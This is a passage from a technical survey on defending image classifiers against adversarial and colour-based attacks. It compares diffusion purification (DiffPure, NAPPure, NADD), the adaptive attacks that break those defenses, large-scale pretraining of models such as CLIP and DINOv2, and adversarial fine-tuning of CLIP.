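$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}$$

The time t* lies between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise), and β(s) sets how quickly the noise builds up. Against L-infinity attacks, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

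A pretrained diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps of size h = 0.001, which makes 100 steps from time 0.1 back to 0. Each step replaces x with

$$x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,h\,\big[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\big]+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z$$

Here s_θ is a neural network that estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and z is fresh random noise. The classifier labels the image at time 0. Both stages are random, so the same input gives a slightly different image each time.

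Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. One shows that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images easier to tell apart. But this doesn't guarantee that any single purified image still belongs to its original class, as Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD*.

The other theorem limits the L2 distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

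$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\epsilon_a\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

where ε_a is the attacker's change, C_δ depends on δ and the number of pixels, and C_s limits the size of the network's output. The last two terms grow with t*, so too much noise can damage the picture. The attacker's change stays in the bound at full size however much noise the defender adds, so the theorem doesn't show that purification removes it. The bound is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image at time 0.1, with δ at 5%, the middle term alone is about 27, whereas an L-infinity attack at 8/255 has an L2 size of at most 3.5 on the same scale. The case for DiffPure therefore rests on experiments.

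### Why the noise doesn't hide a recolouring

For the kind of diffusion model that Nie and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, β usually rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. The integral of β up to time 0.1 is then 0.1095, so α is about 0.90. Diffusing the image to that time multiplies each channel value, on a scale from −1 to 1, by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32.

Suppose an attacker raises the red channel by 0.06 everywhere in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 15 steps out of 255. On the diffusion model's scale the shift is 0.12, or 0.11 after the shrinking, so in any single pixel the noise is nearly three times as large. But the noise differs from pixel to pixel and mostly cancels out in an average. Over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the average error is only

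$$\frac{0.32}{\sqrt{1024}}=0.01$$

The shift is the same in every pixel, so its average stays at 0.11, eleven times the error. On a 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet picture, the noise cancels out more, leaving an error of about 0.002 at time 0.15.

To hide the shift on CIFAR-10, the defender would have to add noise up to a diffusion time of about 0.52. At that point each channel value has been scaled to about a quarter of its original size, and the noise has a standard deviation nearly four times that scaling factor, so little of the picture is left to classify. A large hue rotation is even harder to hide. Turning the red pixel (200, 60, 60) yellow raises its green value by about 1.04 after the scaling at time 0.1, which is more than three times the standard deviation of the noise in that value.

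The calculation doesn't show whether the attack succeeds, because a small pixel pattern survives the noise too. A change of 8/255 in every channel value is only about a fifth of the noise in each value. But someone who knew which of the 3,072 values the attacker had raised and lowered could add the raised ones and subtract the lowered ones, and the pattern would then be about ten times the noise in the total. DiffPure presumably removes such patterns because its diffusion model learned from photographs, which rarely contain them. Photographs do vary in average colour, so the model is unlikely to turn a yellow truck back into a red one.

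The denoising steps may still change colours. They might push an unusual colour, such as a frog's purple skin, towards a more common one, or smooth away false edges that ReColorAdv creates. Nie and colleagues name colour as one of DiffPure's two major limitations, writing that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure therefore cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

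### DiffPure's own tests on unseen attacks

To test DiffPure on attacks beyond the usual bounds, Nie and colleagues used Laidlaw and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. They set the diffusion time to 0.125 and evaluated DiffPure on 512 random test images. The table's other figures come from Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Defense | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
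| L-infinity training | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| StAdv training | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure has the highest accuracy in every column, although it was not trained on any attack. Under StAdv, it beats a classifier trained on StAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues had also used ReColorAdv, which Nie and colleagues left out of the comparison.

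The best time depends on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack has to compromise. In a separate test, accuracy under attack peaked at a time of 0.075 for L-infinity changes, 0.1 for L2 changes and 0.15 for StAdv, while clean accuracy fell steadily as the time increased. A later time would do little against recolouring, by the calculation above, and would lower clean accuracy further.

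### Attacks that differentiate through the purifier

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss through the whole chain of denoising steps, averaged over the random draws. If P(x; ω_k) is the purified image for draw k, f the classifier, y the right label and L the loss, the attacker computes

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(P(x;\omega_k)),\,y\big)$$

and moves the image along g, as in PGD. The direct way to compute each gradient stores the network's internal values at every denoising step, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps.

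Nie and colleagues avoided storing intermediate steps by using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards from the purified image. Its gradients are only as accurate as the numerical solver. They checked the gradients on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, where the error shrank with the step size, but a neural network working on 3,072 values is a much harder case.

DiffPure's accuracy varies widely with the attack. These are the figures for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, with the noise stopping at time 0.1:

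| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack images made against the classifier without the purifier | 89.6% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 85.4% |
| Gradient attack that treats the purifier as changing nothing in the backward pass | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.6% |

An attack on the classifier alone does no harm. Against an attack that uses adjoint gradients, DiffPure still beat the 65.2% reached by the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra data.

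Later researchers found that the adjoint gradients had made the attack too weak. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), compared them with gradients computed directly, either through the full process or through a surrogate process that approximates it. They also found that PGD with averaging over random draws fools diffusion purifiers more often than AutoAttack does. Other researchers used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the steps and recomputes the rest. This lets the full gradient fit in memory but takes longer. According to *ADBM* (2024), the checkpointing attack used too few iterations or random draws, and the surrogate attack did not compute the full gradient.

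*ADBM* reports new figures for DiffPure in its appendix, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With 100 noising steps, which should correspond to time 0.1, accuracy under attack was 42.2%, compared with the 70.6% originally reported. With 150 steps it rose to 49.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.9%. Clean accuracy at 100 steps is three points higher than Nie and colleagues reported, so the set-ups differ and the attack may not account for the whole drop from 70.6%. Still, by these figures DiffPure at 100 steps keeps 46% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 79% by the original ones. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 52% of its clean accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

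Much of the original advantage seems to have come from randomness. Nie and colleagues also tried a deterministic reverse process, which adds no fresh noise during denoising. It had 90.8% clean accuracy but only 39.9% under AutoAttack, 31 points below the random version and close to the 42.2% that the random version later reached under a stronger attack. The fresh noise may have mostly made the gradients harder to estimate. Nie and colleagues prefer the explanation that randomness itself protects a classifier, as in randomized smoothing. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

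*DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles for general-purpose attacks on purifiers: randomness, memory cost, and gradients that vanish or explode over a long chain of steps. Its attack is designed to overcome them and succeeds against diffusion purifiers. The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of defenses. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) finds that adversarial training does better than purification under PGD with averaging but worse under AutoAttack. A comparison that uses only AutoAttack therefore favours purification.

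Even the later defenses may look stronger than they are. Lee and Kim proposed an improved purifier along with their attack, but *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) notes that they tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed for the new defense.

### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

An attacker may not need access to the defender's purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, optimized L-infinity changes of at most 4/255 through a purifier based on DDIM, the deterministic form of the denoising process. They then fed the images to eight other defenses without access to those defenses' gradients or outputs. On average, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of the images that every system had classified correctly before the attack.

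Three of the eight defenses were simple operations (a mean filter, added noise with blurring, and JPEG compression), so the average doesn't show how the five diffusion purifiers did on their own. Every system also used the same classifier, which the attacker knew. Even so, keeping a purifier secret seems to offer little protection when a similar one is public.

A uniform recolouring might transfer even more easily, because any purifier that preserves average colour would pass it on to the classifier. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues used only L-infinity changes, so this is a guess.

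### NAPPure: estimating the image and the change together

Standard purifiers assume that the attacker added something small to each pixel. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, instead model how the attacker produced the image. They write the attacked image as x_adv = f(x, ε), where f is a known kind of change, such as blurring, and ε holds its unknown settings. NAPPure then looks for the clean image x and the settings ε that together best explain the attacked image:

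$$\min_{x,\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\big\|D(x+\sigma n;\sigma)-x\big\|_2^2+\lambda_1\,\phi(\varepsilon)+\lambda_2\,\big\|x_{\text{adv}}-f(x,\varepsilon)\big\|_2^2$$

D is a diffusion model's denoiser, n is random noise, and σ is the noise's strength. The first term is small when the denoiser can recover x from a noisy copy, which tends to happen when x looks like a natural photograph. The second term penalizes large changes; when the change moves pixels, φ is the squared length of the flow field. The last term requires that applying the change to x reproduces the attacked image.

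The search starts with x equal to the attacked image and ε set to no change, then adjusts x and ε in turn, usually for 500 rounds. If f can add any amount to any pixel and the penalty is constant, some ε can always make up the difference between x and the attacked image, so the last term has no effect and only the search for a likely photograph remains. Restricting f to a specific form of change rules out most of those solutions.

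The table shows accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The defense in the last row, NAPPure-joint, models all four attacks together without assuming which one was used. NAPPure has a different version for each attack, so its clean accuracy varies.

| Defense | Clean | Additive, 8/255 | Blur | Patch | Flow distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 89.3% | 79.1% | 59.4% | 69.7% | 23.1% |
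| NAPPure | 84.4–91.9% | 82.8% | 66.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| NAPPure-joint | 87.3% | 76.6% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 25.4% |

NAPPure's largest gain is against flow distortion, which moves pixels as StAdv does. It doubles DiffPure's accuracy there, but its clean accuracy is lowest in that setting, at 84.4%. Most of the gain disappears when the type of attack is unknown. NAPPure-joint averages 59.7% over the four attacks, barely above DiffPure's 57.8%, and does worse than DiffPure against additive changes. The joint version is more useful when an attacker combines all four changes. On GTSRB, a set of photographed traffic signs, it kept 54.5% accuracy under such an attack, while DiffPure kept 30.0%.

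Nan and colleagues also tuned λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each attack, choosing the values that worked best on attacked validation images. Against flow distortion on GTSRB, with λ₂ at 5, raising λ₁ from 0.01 to 1 cut accuracy from 57% to 6%.

All these accuracies are probably too high. Nan and colleagues attacked every defense with APGD-CE, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, but they don't mention averaging over random draws or explain how they computed gradients through hundreds of rounds of optimization. They report 79.1% accuracy for DiffPure against additive changes, while *ADBM* reports 42.2% at the same bound. The two papers used different diffusion models, but a weak attack more likely explains most of the gap, and NAPPure's figures come from the same attack.

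None of the tests includes a colour attack. In principle, the method could handle one if f rotated the hue, ε were the angle, and φ penalized large angles. But if an attack turns a red truck yellow, both versions are plausible photographs, so the denoiser gives little reason to prefer either, and the penalty on rotation keeps the truck yellow. The method could work for grass that has turned pink, because green grass should be much more likely under the diffusion model. An attack such as ColorFool, which keeps vegetation and sky within natural colour ranges, would leave fewer implausible colours to correct.

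### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model can also classify images directly. A diffusion classifier uses a model trained with class labels, so the denoiser D takes a class c as an extra input. The method adds noise to the image, denoises it once for each class, and returns the class that gives the best reconstruction:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\;w(\sigma)\,\big\|D(x+\sigma n;\sigma,c)-x\big\|_2^2$$

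where w(σ) weights the noise levels. Unlike purification, this doesn't leave the decision to a standard classifier that small changes can fool.

It might also handle recolouring better. A truck of any colour should be easier to reconstruct as a truck than as a bird, because the method compares classes on the same image. But a class whose training photographs are nearly all one colour would be at a disadvantage, and a lime turned yellow might well fit "lemon" best. These are predictions from the method's design, not test results.

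The main drawback is compute. Each noise level takes one pass through the denoiser per class, or ten passes on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet, and averaging over σ and n requires many noise levels. Nan and colleagues used a purifier from work that also proposed a diffusion classifier, but they left out the classifier to compare only the purification methods.

### Clean accuracy and compute

Purification lowers clean accuracy about as much as L-infinity training does on CIFAR-10, and less on ImageNet. In Nan and colleagues' tests, DiffPure lowered it from 96.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.8% to 69.9% on ImageNet. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, L-infinity training lowered the clean accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 by 13.7 points.

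Accuracy falls more when the answer depends on fine detail. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put diffusion purifiers in front of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. One task was answering questions about writing in photographs. Shrinking each photograph to the diffusion model's 256 by 256 pixels, the usual practice, lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the photograph in overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points when the model took a vote over 20 random purifications, and by 10.8 points when it averaged the scores from four purifications.

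The same study had the model choose a product from a web page while an attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255. With a diffusion purifier, the model kept 85.0% accuracy. With JPEG compression, coarser colour levels or added noise, it kept at most 40.0% at settings that lowered clean accuracy no more than the purifier did. The attacker knew the model but not the purifier, and attacks of this kind made DiffPure look much more robust on CIFAR-10 than it was.

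Purification is also much slower than ordinary classification. Nguyen and colleagues timed several purifiers on one Nvidia H100 graphics card with ImageNet images:

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim, one run | 200 | 15.88 |
| Lee and Kim, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 |

Nguyen and colleagues designed NADD, the fastest of the four, to use more noise than earlier purifiers while repeatedly pulling the result back towards the input. They report 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, two percentage points above the previous best they cite. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack to be the weaker test for purifiers, so this figure too may overstate robustness. Pulling the result towards the input would also tend to preserve an attacker's colours, because the defender has only the recoloured image to pull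 towards.

Diffusion purifiers are slow to evaluate as well as to run. Nie and colleagues report 50 to 150 passes through the network for each attack iteration, which is why they tested only 512 images. Räber and colleagues excluded diffusion models from their study of purifiers because evaluating them at scale takes too much compute. Trying all 360 whole-degree hue rotations once on each of 512 ImageNet images needs no gradients, but on one graphics card it would take about nine days with DiffPure, at 4.13 seconds per image, or a little over two days with NADD. Repeating each rotation to average over the purifier's randomness would multiply that time.

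## Large-scale pretraining

Another defense is to pretrain the classifier on a collection of images hundreds or thousands of times larger than ImageNet. Such a collection contains trucks in many colours, drawings of trucks and trucks in fog, so a change of colour or style should be less likely to confuse a network trained on it. Results on random colour shifts and fixed sets of unusual images support this for the best models, though the size of the collection seems to matter less than the size of the network. Optimized attacks provide much weaker support, and none of the studies below optimizes a recolouring against these models.

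### How these models classify an image

CLIP learns from images paired with captions. Its image encoder φ and text encoder ψ turn an image and a caption into vectors in the same space, and training moves matching pairs closer together. To classify an image x, as *Robust CLIP* (2024) sets out, the user writes a caption t_k such as "A photo of a truck" for every class k and picks the class whose caption vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector:

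$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

CLIP can classify images without training on the list of classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Like CLIP, the newer SigLIP 2 learns from images and text, but it uses a different loss. DINOv2 learns from images alone and can be turned into a classifier by training an extra layer on labelled images. Vision-language models such as PaliGemma pass an image encoder's output to a language model.

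The caption vectors stay fixed during an attack, so an attacker can treat CLIP as an ordinary image classifier. Someone who has the weights could run unmodified versions of PGD, ReColorAdv or the composite attack on it.

### Random colour shifts

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on the ImageNet validation images. They shifted each image's hue by a random amount, drawn from the whole colour wheel. In separate tests they multiplied saturation or contrast by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9, or changed the brightness. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the hue and brightness changes flipped. The last column estimates accuracy under the hue shift by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correct answers that the shift did not flip. True accuracy is slightly higher, because a shift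 occasionally corrects a mistake. In the model names, S, B, L, H and G stand for increasing network sizes.

| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Flipped by hue | Flipped by brightness | Accuracy left after hue shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.0% | 14.6% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| SwinV2-L | 14 million | 87.2% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 81.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 400 million | 59.6% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 43.2% |
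| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 400 million | 70.8% | 17.0% | 12.6% | 58.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 5 billion | 81.3% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 22 billion | 74.1% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 69.4% |
| PaliGemma | 22 billion | 83.7% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 74.1% |
| DINOv2-S | 142 million | 80.9% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 86.7% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 84.9% |

DINOv2-G is the best evidence that large-scale pretraining helps against colour shifts. It loses about one in fifty of its correct answers under a random hue shift, compared with one in seven for ResNet-50. But pretraining on a large collection doesn't guarantee this robustness. OpenAI's smaller CLIP model loses almost twice as many correct answers as ResNet-50, despite training on over 300 times as many images. One possible reason is that captions often mention colour, so CLIP's training rewards the encoder for recording it.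 SwinV2-L, with 14 million labelled images, does about as well as SigLIP 2 with 22 billion.

Pretraining can improve clean accuracy, the share of clean accuracy kept after a change, or accuracy under the worst change an attacker can find, but improving one doesn't always improve the others. SigLIP 2 has lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 but keeps a larger share of it under hue shifts (94% against 85%), so their accuracy under those shifts is almost equal.

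One random hue shift per image is a weak test of robustness to an attacker who can try many hues. With ResNet-50s, the ten-step hue search of Hsiung and colleagues made 34.3% of correct answers wrong, more than twice the 14.6% for one random shift here, though the two studies used different weights.

### How much the amount of data matters

Across all their tests, which also include corruptions, changed backgrounds and patterned masks, Zimmerli and colleagues found that ten times as much training data goes with an average of 3.2 percentage points fewer flipped answers. But larger networks usually train on more data. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the average percentage of flipped answers was

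$$137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

By this formula, ten times as much data removes only half a point, while a network ten times larger removes 12.5 points. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the formula describes a pattern among them and can't predict how more data would affect any one of them.

Comparisons within model families fit the same pattern. The four DINOv2 models were trained on the same 142 million images, and hue shifts flip 7.0% of the smallest model's correct answers and 2.1% of the largest model's. Among CLIP ViT-L/14 models, the share flipped fell only from 16.1% to 14.5% when MetaCLIP's training set grew from 400 million to 2.5 billion images. The share was 10.8% for a model of the same size trained on two billion images filtered for quality.

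### Paintings, sketches and generated animals

Pretraining on image-text pairs has its clearest advantage on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. Zimmerli and colleagues compared accuracy there with accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Four CLIP models of size L lost between 6.3% and 9.5% of their accuracy, while two smaller BEiTv2 models, trained on ImageNet collections of 1.2 and 14 million images, lost 35.2% and 30.8%. The better BEiTv2 model scores 97.1% on the photographs and the best CLIP model 95.6%, but from these figures I estimate that they would score about 67% and 90% on the renditions.

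Random hue shifts reverse this ranking. They flip 7.9% of the same BEiTv2 model's correct answers and 11.5% of the CLIP model's. Resistance to changes of style therefore doesn't imply resistance to changes of colour. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that web collections already contain many artistic renditions, which would explain CLIP's success on ImageNet-R. Hue-shifted images are probably much rarer in these collections.

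Edited attributes are harder for CLIP. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) made pictures of ten kinds of animal with an image generator. They used a genetic algorithm to find prompts that gave misleading pictures, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". The algorithm started with 20 prompts per animal and combined and altered them over eight generations, favouring those whose pictures fooled a target classifier but still matched a caption such as "a photo of a cat" according to CLIP. The final pictures fooled the target more than 84% of the time. Jia and colleagues then tested other models on such pictures, and CLIP classified 38.25% correctly. SigLIP 2 did best on nearly all of their tests.

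For most models this is a transfer test, because the search optimized the prompts against a different classifier. It also doesn't isolate colour, since a prompt can change colour, clothing, pose and weather together. The label check is weak too, because a picture can match "a photo of a dog" fairly well but match another animal's caption better. Only people could judge whether it still clearly shows a dog.

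### Optimized overlays on DINOv2

The 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA evaluates pretrained models, and DINOv2 ranks first in its main table. The last row below repeats the best Lp-trained model from that table. The ConvNeXt-V2 model had self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, and was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Model | Clean | Mean of eight attacks | Share of clean accuracy kept | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | JPEG | Snow |
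|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 19.2% | 22% | 21.4% | 16.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 32% | 17.7% | 46.2% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 34% | 13.8% | 8.1% | 52.6% | 27.1% |

DINOv2 has the highest mean accuracy under attack, but the L-infinity-trained model keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy. DINOv2 does far better than that model against Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons and far worse against JPEG and Snow.

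Kaufmann and colleagues also compared ConvNeXt networks with ConvNeXt V2, which adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalization layer. Mean accuracy under attack rises from 5.1% to 9.8% at about 28 million parameters, and from 10.6% to 19.1% at 198 million. Clean accuracy rises by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. These gains came from pretraining, the new layer or both.

DINOv2's score is probably too high, however. Kaufmann and colleagues first attacked it with PGD inside an L-infinity bound, then with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks:

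| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large | ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 16.7% | 46.8% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 14.4% | 23.9% |
| AutoAttack's two attacks, 2/255 | 0.0% | 43.6% |
| AutoAttack's two attacks, 8/255 | 0.0% | 18.4% |

DINOv2's accuracy under PGD barely falls when the perturbation bound grows fourfold, which resembles one of Athalye and colleagues' symptoms of masked gradients. The AutoAttack results confirm that adversarial examples existed for nearly all the images on which PGD failed. The eight overlay attacks also use PGD, to optimize the overlay's settings, so a better search might lower the 27.7% considerably. The AutoAttack test covered only pixel changes, and the paper recommends using AutoAttack as a comparison in future work.

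### Transfer and diffusion-made attacks

Transferred overlays reduce accuracy much less than white-box ones. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a small ConvNeXt-V2 model had 82.1% clean accuracy and 74.7% under random, unoptimized overlays. Its accuracy was between 65% and 68% under overlays that Kaufmann and colleagues optimized against three other networks, but 12.2% under overlays optimized against the model itself. Someone who tested only transferred overlays would conclude that the model keeps about 80% of its clean accuracy, when it keeps 15% in the white-box case.

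DINOv2's 27.7% doesn't directly measure robustness to recolouring or texture removal, because the score leaves out the HSV and Texture attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed list ten papers that use diffusion models to attack vision-language models, but they group these under jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce harmful output. Jailbreak success rates don't show how often the model mislabels a redrawn photograph.

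The results described here don't cover CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 or current vision-language models under optimized hue rotation, ReColorAdv, texture transfer or diffusion edits of photographs, so whether these models would resist such attacks remains open.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP is easy to fool with small pixel changes, so several groups have fine-tuned its image encoder with adversarial training. TeCoA uses class labels and trains the encoder to keep an attacked image closest to its correct caption. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder, FARE minimizes

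$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

so that the new encoder gives an attacked image z nearly the same vector as the original encoder gave the clean image x_i. Models that take CLIP vectors as input can then use the new encoder without retraining. Fine-tuning is also short. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* used two epochs at a bound of 4/255 for both methods.

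FARE's training objective does not directly protect against recolourings outside its perturbation bound. If the original encoder places a yellow truck near "a photo of a bus", FARE trains the new encoder to place it there too, so any resistance to large colour changes would be a side effect.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) compares fine-tuned encoders on 16 datasets under an attack of size 1/255. FARE's encoder is more sensitive to changes in the image than TeCoA's and less robust to the attack. The paper argues that reducing this sensitivity makes the encoder less expressive, and warns against relying on adversarial fine-tuning alone. A less sensitive encoder may also lose cues that would help it recognize a recoloured object.

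Newer methods change the text used in training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) finds that an image built to lower its similarity to one caption may still match a richer description, so its training attack lowers the average similarity to several descriptions. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet, guided by captions, and tests it on 16 other datasets. Removing nouns from the captions improved its robustness in texture classification, where the labels are adjectives. That result is about recognizing textures in attacked images, not about resisting attacks that replace an object's texture.

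In the tests closest to semantic attacks, fine-tuned CLIP models did worse than ordinary ones. Jia and colleagues tested six fine-tuned models, four using FARE and two using TeCoA. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 models misclassify them, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. People label about 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly. Neither set contains recoloured images or images optimized against the fine-tuned encoders.

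Zimmerli and colleagues did test whether fine-tuning carries over to new colours, but with ResNet-50s and a fixed pattern instead of CLIP and an Lp attack. They laid a half-transparent mask of coloured polygons over half the training images and fine-tuned for three epochs. Clean accuracy was 75% to 77% after fine-tuning, compared with 80.0% for the original network. Masks with five-sided and twenty-sided polygons, which were not in the training set, flipped fewer than 16% of the fine-tuned networks' correct answers, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% of the original network's. The protection weakened when the polygons had colours missing from training, especially for the network trained on a single colour scheme.
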